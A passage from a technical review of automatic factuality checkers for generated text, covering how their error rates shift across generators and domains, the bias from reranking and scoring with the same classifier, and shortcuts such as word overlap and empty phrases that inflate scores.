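The figures also imply that a checker's false-alarm rate depends on which model wrote the text. Bespoke-7B flagged 9.9% of GPT-4's sentences, so it can have flagged at most about 10% of the correct ones. It flagged 50.8% of Llama 2 70B's sentences, so even if it caught every real error, it must have flagged at least 39% of the correct ones. The formula requires a single specificity, but no one value fits both generators.

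Godbole and Jia tried the formula anyway, along with two remedies that change the checker's threshold, the probability below which it calls a sentence unsupported. In each case they used one generator's labelled texts to adjust Bespoke-7B and then estimated the error rates of the other five. These are the average errors in those estimates, in percentage points:

| Adjustment | Yelp descriptions | Answers to web questions | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Recent news summaries |
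|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Correction formula | 26.9 | 7.2 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Threshold that gives the right error rate | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | 19.3 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

The formula made three of the four estimates worse. It added the most error when the labelled texts came from a good generator, because they contained too few errors to measure recall. On Yelp, the average error was 62 points when the adjustment used GPT-4's texts and 9 points when it used texts from Llama 2 13B, the model that made the most errors.

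Choosing the threshold that gives the right error rate on the labelled texts was the only remedy that helped on all four datasets. The remaining error of 6 points on Yelp is larger than the true error rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the method can't measure the error rates of the best generators. Choosing the threshold this way also doesn't make individual alarms more reliable, because a checker can get the right total by missing ten faulty sentences and flagging ten good ones.

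Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. This measure gives the few faulty sentences as much total weight as the many correct ones, so the threshold that maximizes it can produce a lot of false alarms.

A safer method is to label a random sample of each generator's texts and use the checker only to refine the result. The version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* is

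θ = faulty share in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all texts − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose people find 3% of the sample faulty, and the checker flags 13% of the sample but 12% of all texts. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, and with a λ of 0.3 the estimate falls to 2.7%. The weight λ depends on how well the checker agrees with people, so a useless checker gets a weight near zero and barely changes the estimate. The method requires new human labels for every generator, but the checker's error rate can differ between generators.

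### Choosing and scoring with the same classifier

Harkous and colleagues used DataTuner's classifier both to choose among five candidate texts and to score the chosen ones. On ViGGO, this reranking raised the texts' score from 92.8% to 97.2% under the classifier and from 82.7% to 86.0% among crowd workers, but lowered it from 82.3% to 74.5% under the hand-written rules.

Reranking the same candidates with a classifier can't lower that classifier's own score, so even a worthless classifier would look good if judged by that score. A classifier that accepted or rejected each text by coin toss would accept 50% of the first candidates but 97% of the texts chosen from five (1 − 0.5⁵), even though the chosen texts would be no better.

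DataTuner's classifier is far more accurate than chance, so part of the rise probably reflects real corrections. But some of the replacements will contain errors that the classifier misses, and those also add to the rise.

The rules may have given a lower score because reranking favoured correct texts with unusual wording, which such rules tend to reject, so the lower score doesn't prove that the texts got worse. On the ViGGO texts that experts labelled, the two checkers performed too similarly to settle which score to believe.

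The fall also seems too large for reranking alone to explain. If both versions of DataTuner had produced the same candidates, reranking would have changed only the texts that went from rejected to accepted, which are 4.4% of the total, so the rules' score could have dropped by at most 4.4 points. It dropped by 7.8 points, so the two versions probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in their candidates, and the figures don't isolate the effect of reranking.

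The crowd workers' ratings are the best of the three pieces of evidence, because the workers had no part in choosing the texts and compared meanings rather than searching for set phrases. The ratings were better with reranking, but by only five texts, rising from 124 to 129 out of 150. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +12 percentage points, so the ratings are compatible with a small loss.

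To avoid the problem, a developer can score the final texts with a check that had no influence on which texts were chosen. A second classifier trained on the same synthetic errors is a poor choice because it would probably miss the same mistakes. Human labels are safer, and they take little work if people label only the texts that changed. In ViGGO's test set of 1,083 texts, the 4.4% that changed come to about 48. Someone who compared those 48 pairs without knowing which version was which would learn more about reranking than they could from the crowd ratings, because only about seven of 150 randomly chosen texts would have changed.

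### Newer generators and new domains

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, tested whether checkers keep their accuracy as generators improve. They combined nine sets of human labels for news summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group came from models that predate the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The newest came from fine-tuned models such as BART and T5, which are themselves old by now. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

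| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest | CNN/Daily Mail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (questions and answers) | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

In Tang and colleagues' study, all nine checkers did worse on CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the newest models, by about ten points on average. QAFactEval was the best on the oldest group but fell behind SummaC-Conv on the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models no longer making obvious errors, such as repetition. They chose a separate threshold for each group, so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain the drop.

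On XSum, where summaries are very short and more freely worded, most of the checkers did slightly better on the newest group. So a newer generator doesn't always make checking harder. The kind of text also matters. For example, QAFactEval caught 79% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries with an invented name or noun phrase but only 55% of those from XSum.

These sources are news articles, but the explanation should also apply to structured data, where older generators made similarly blatant errors, such as giving a person's name as the airport's runway length. Consistent with this, the two small judges caught most of T5-Large's errors on WebNLG but agreed with people no better than chance on Nemotron's texts.

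*HalluPeer* reports a more reassuring result for detectors trained on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews and tested on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. F1 changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average for the first of three tasks, and generally by no more than 0.05 for the other two, so the detectors had evidently learned more than Qwen's style. But all three models followed the same list of error types and procedure, so the test doesn't cover generators that make new kinds of error.

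*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) argues that any fixed source of synthetic errors eventually becomes too easy for the detector, which then stops improving. It proposes training the error-writing model alongside the detector so that the errors keep getting harder. Human-labelled errors are another remedy, and *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* found them more effective for training than synthetic ones. But the labelled errors have to come from recent generators, or the detector will learn to find errors that no longer occur.

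Moving to a new domain can change a checker's behaviour more than a new generator does. In the tests by Godbole and Jia, MiniCheck-RoBERTa's false-alarm rate ranged from 10% on one dataset to 65% on another. Bespoke-7B and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, but on five of the 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that either one flagged. On answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of the unsupported sentences and passed 68% of the supported ones, while for Bespoke-7B the two rates were almost exactly swapped. *FaithLens* (2025) also notes that general-purpose checkers still perform unevenly across tasks, since each task may have its own kinds of error.

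### Shared words and small edits

A checker can do well on ordinary tests by measuring how much a text resembles its source. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, looked for such shortcuts in six checkers for news summaries. They first read 140 of FactCC's mistakes to see what caused them, then wrote rules that alter sentences in four ways:

- Replace a verb or adjective with its antonym, which makes the sentence false.
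- Change a number or date, either to a wrong value or to an equivalent such as "before May 2003" for "October 2002".
- Replace a name with another one, or shorten it harmlessly.
- Remove a clause or phrase, which leaves the sentence true.

Applying these rules to six sets of sentences gave 24 tests. In a manual check of 50 examples per rule, more than 90% had the right label.

A RoBERTa model trained for entailment accepted 93% of sentences copied from the article. After a program replaced a word with its antonym, the model still accepted 88%. FactCC accepted only 41% of the sentences in human-written summaries, which use different words from the article. Both results suggest that these models rely heavily on words shared with the article.

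Antonyms and wrong numbers are just as serious in a text about a table, which may say "more than" instead of "less than". The exact figures apply less well to data-to-text generation. A text written from triples has no source sentence to copy, although the template sentences that entailment checks use are similar to one. Chen and colleagues also removed the neutral examples from the RoBERTa model's training data, so it differs slightly from the model that Dušek and Kasner used. Removing a phrase is harmless in a summary but is often an omission in data-to-text generation.

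As a remedy, they retrained FactCC on half of its original data, with and without 34,912 examples altered by the same rules. These are its accuracies on one set of real summaries and on altered versions of them:

| Test | Without altered examples | With altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real summaries | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Antonyms | 9.0% | 80.5% |
| Numbers and dates | 52.2% | 87.0% |
| Names | 82.1% | 87.3% |
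| Removed phrases | 86.1% | 96.7% |

Accuracy on antonyms rose by more than 70 points, while accuracy on the real summaries didn't improve. On three other sets of real summaries, it rose by one to four points. The training fixed the weaknesses it targeted, but in real summaries those errors either were rare or took other forms. A good result on a stress test is weak evidence of accuracy on real output if the checker trained on the same rules.

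Godbole and Jia tested newer trained classifiers as well as prompted judges, and both still made errors linked to word overlap. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported sentences that shared many word pairs with the source. They were also more likely to reject a correct sentence if it shared few word pairs with the source.

Checkers with a short input limit split a long source and compare each sentence with one piece at a time, so they may also reject a correct sentence that draws on two pieces. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-7B do this with long Yelp records, the share of correct sentences it rejected rose from 19% to 29%. A model that can read the whole record avoids this problem.

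### Scores that rise without new facts

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six factuality metrics for summaries, including a prompt for GPT-4o mini and the RoBERTa-based AlignScore. They trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They classed examples as easy if the network was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard examples. This suggests that the metrics rely on shortcuts but does not prove it, since mislabelled and truly difficult examples would also tend to end up in the hard group.

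Their second, more direct experiment took summaries with errors and compared how scores changed when people corrected the facts with how they changed when GPT-4 only reworded the text. Several metrics' scores changed more after some harmless edits than after the corrections. Scores from QuestEval, the summary metric that Data-QuestEval adapts, hardly changed after corrections. Adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source often raised a score as much as fixing the error did.

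Empty phrases also raised scores. Adding "the document discusses" to the end of a summary raised its scores on several trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as a factual correction. In one example, chosen for its large effect, AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the addition of a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

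A generator isn't especially likely to produce such phrases on its own. The risk is greater when a program selects texts by a checker's score or trains a generator to raise that score, because both processes favour wording that scores well, whether or not it is accurate. This is another reason to score the result with a different check.

A metric whose scores stay stable under edits that preserve meaning isn't necessarily accurate. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reworded summaries of long documents without changing their meaning. The scores of all six metrics in the study shifted, though MiniCheck's moved very little. A metric that gave every text the same score would pass this test perfectly, so a stress test also needs edits that change the meaning.

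GPT-4o mini was the most robust metric in the study by Ramprasad and Wallace, and the empty phrases barely affected it. Its weakness was a tendency to rely on prior knowledge instead of the article. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that matched the real facts. It preferred the factually correct but unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

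The effect is small, but it matters for structured data, where a record may be newer than the judge's training data or may contain a mistake. A judge that relies on what it learned in training could pass a text that corrects the record and flag one that reports it faithfully. A developer can test for this by changing some values in the data, using templates to write texts that match the changed values, and counting how many of those texts the judge rejects.
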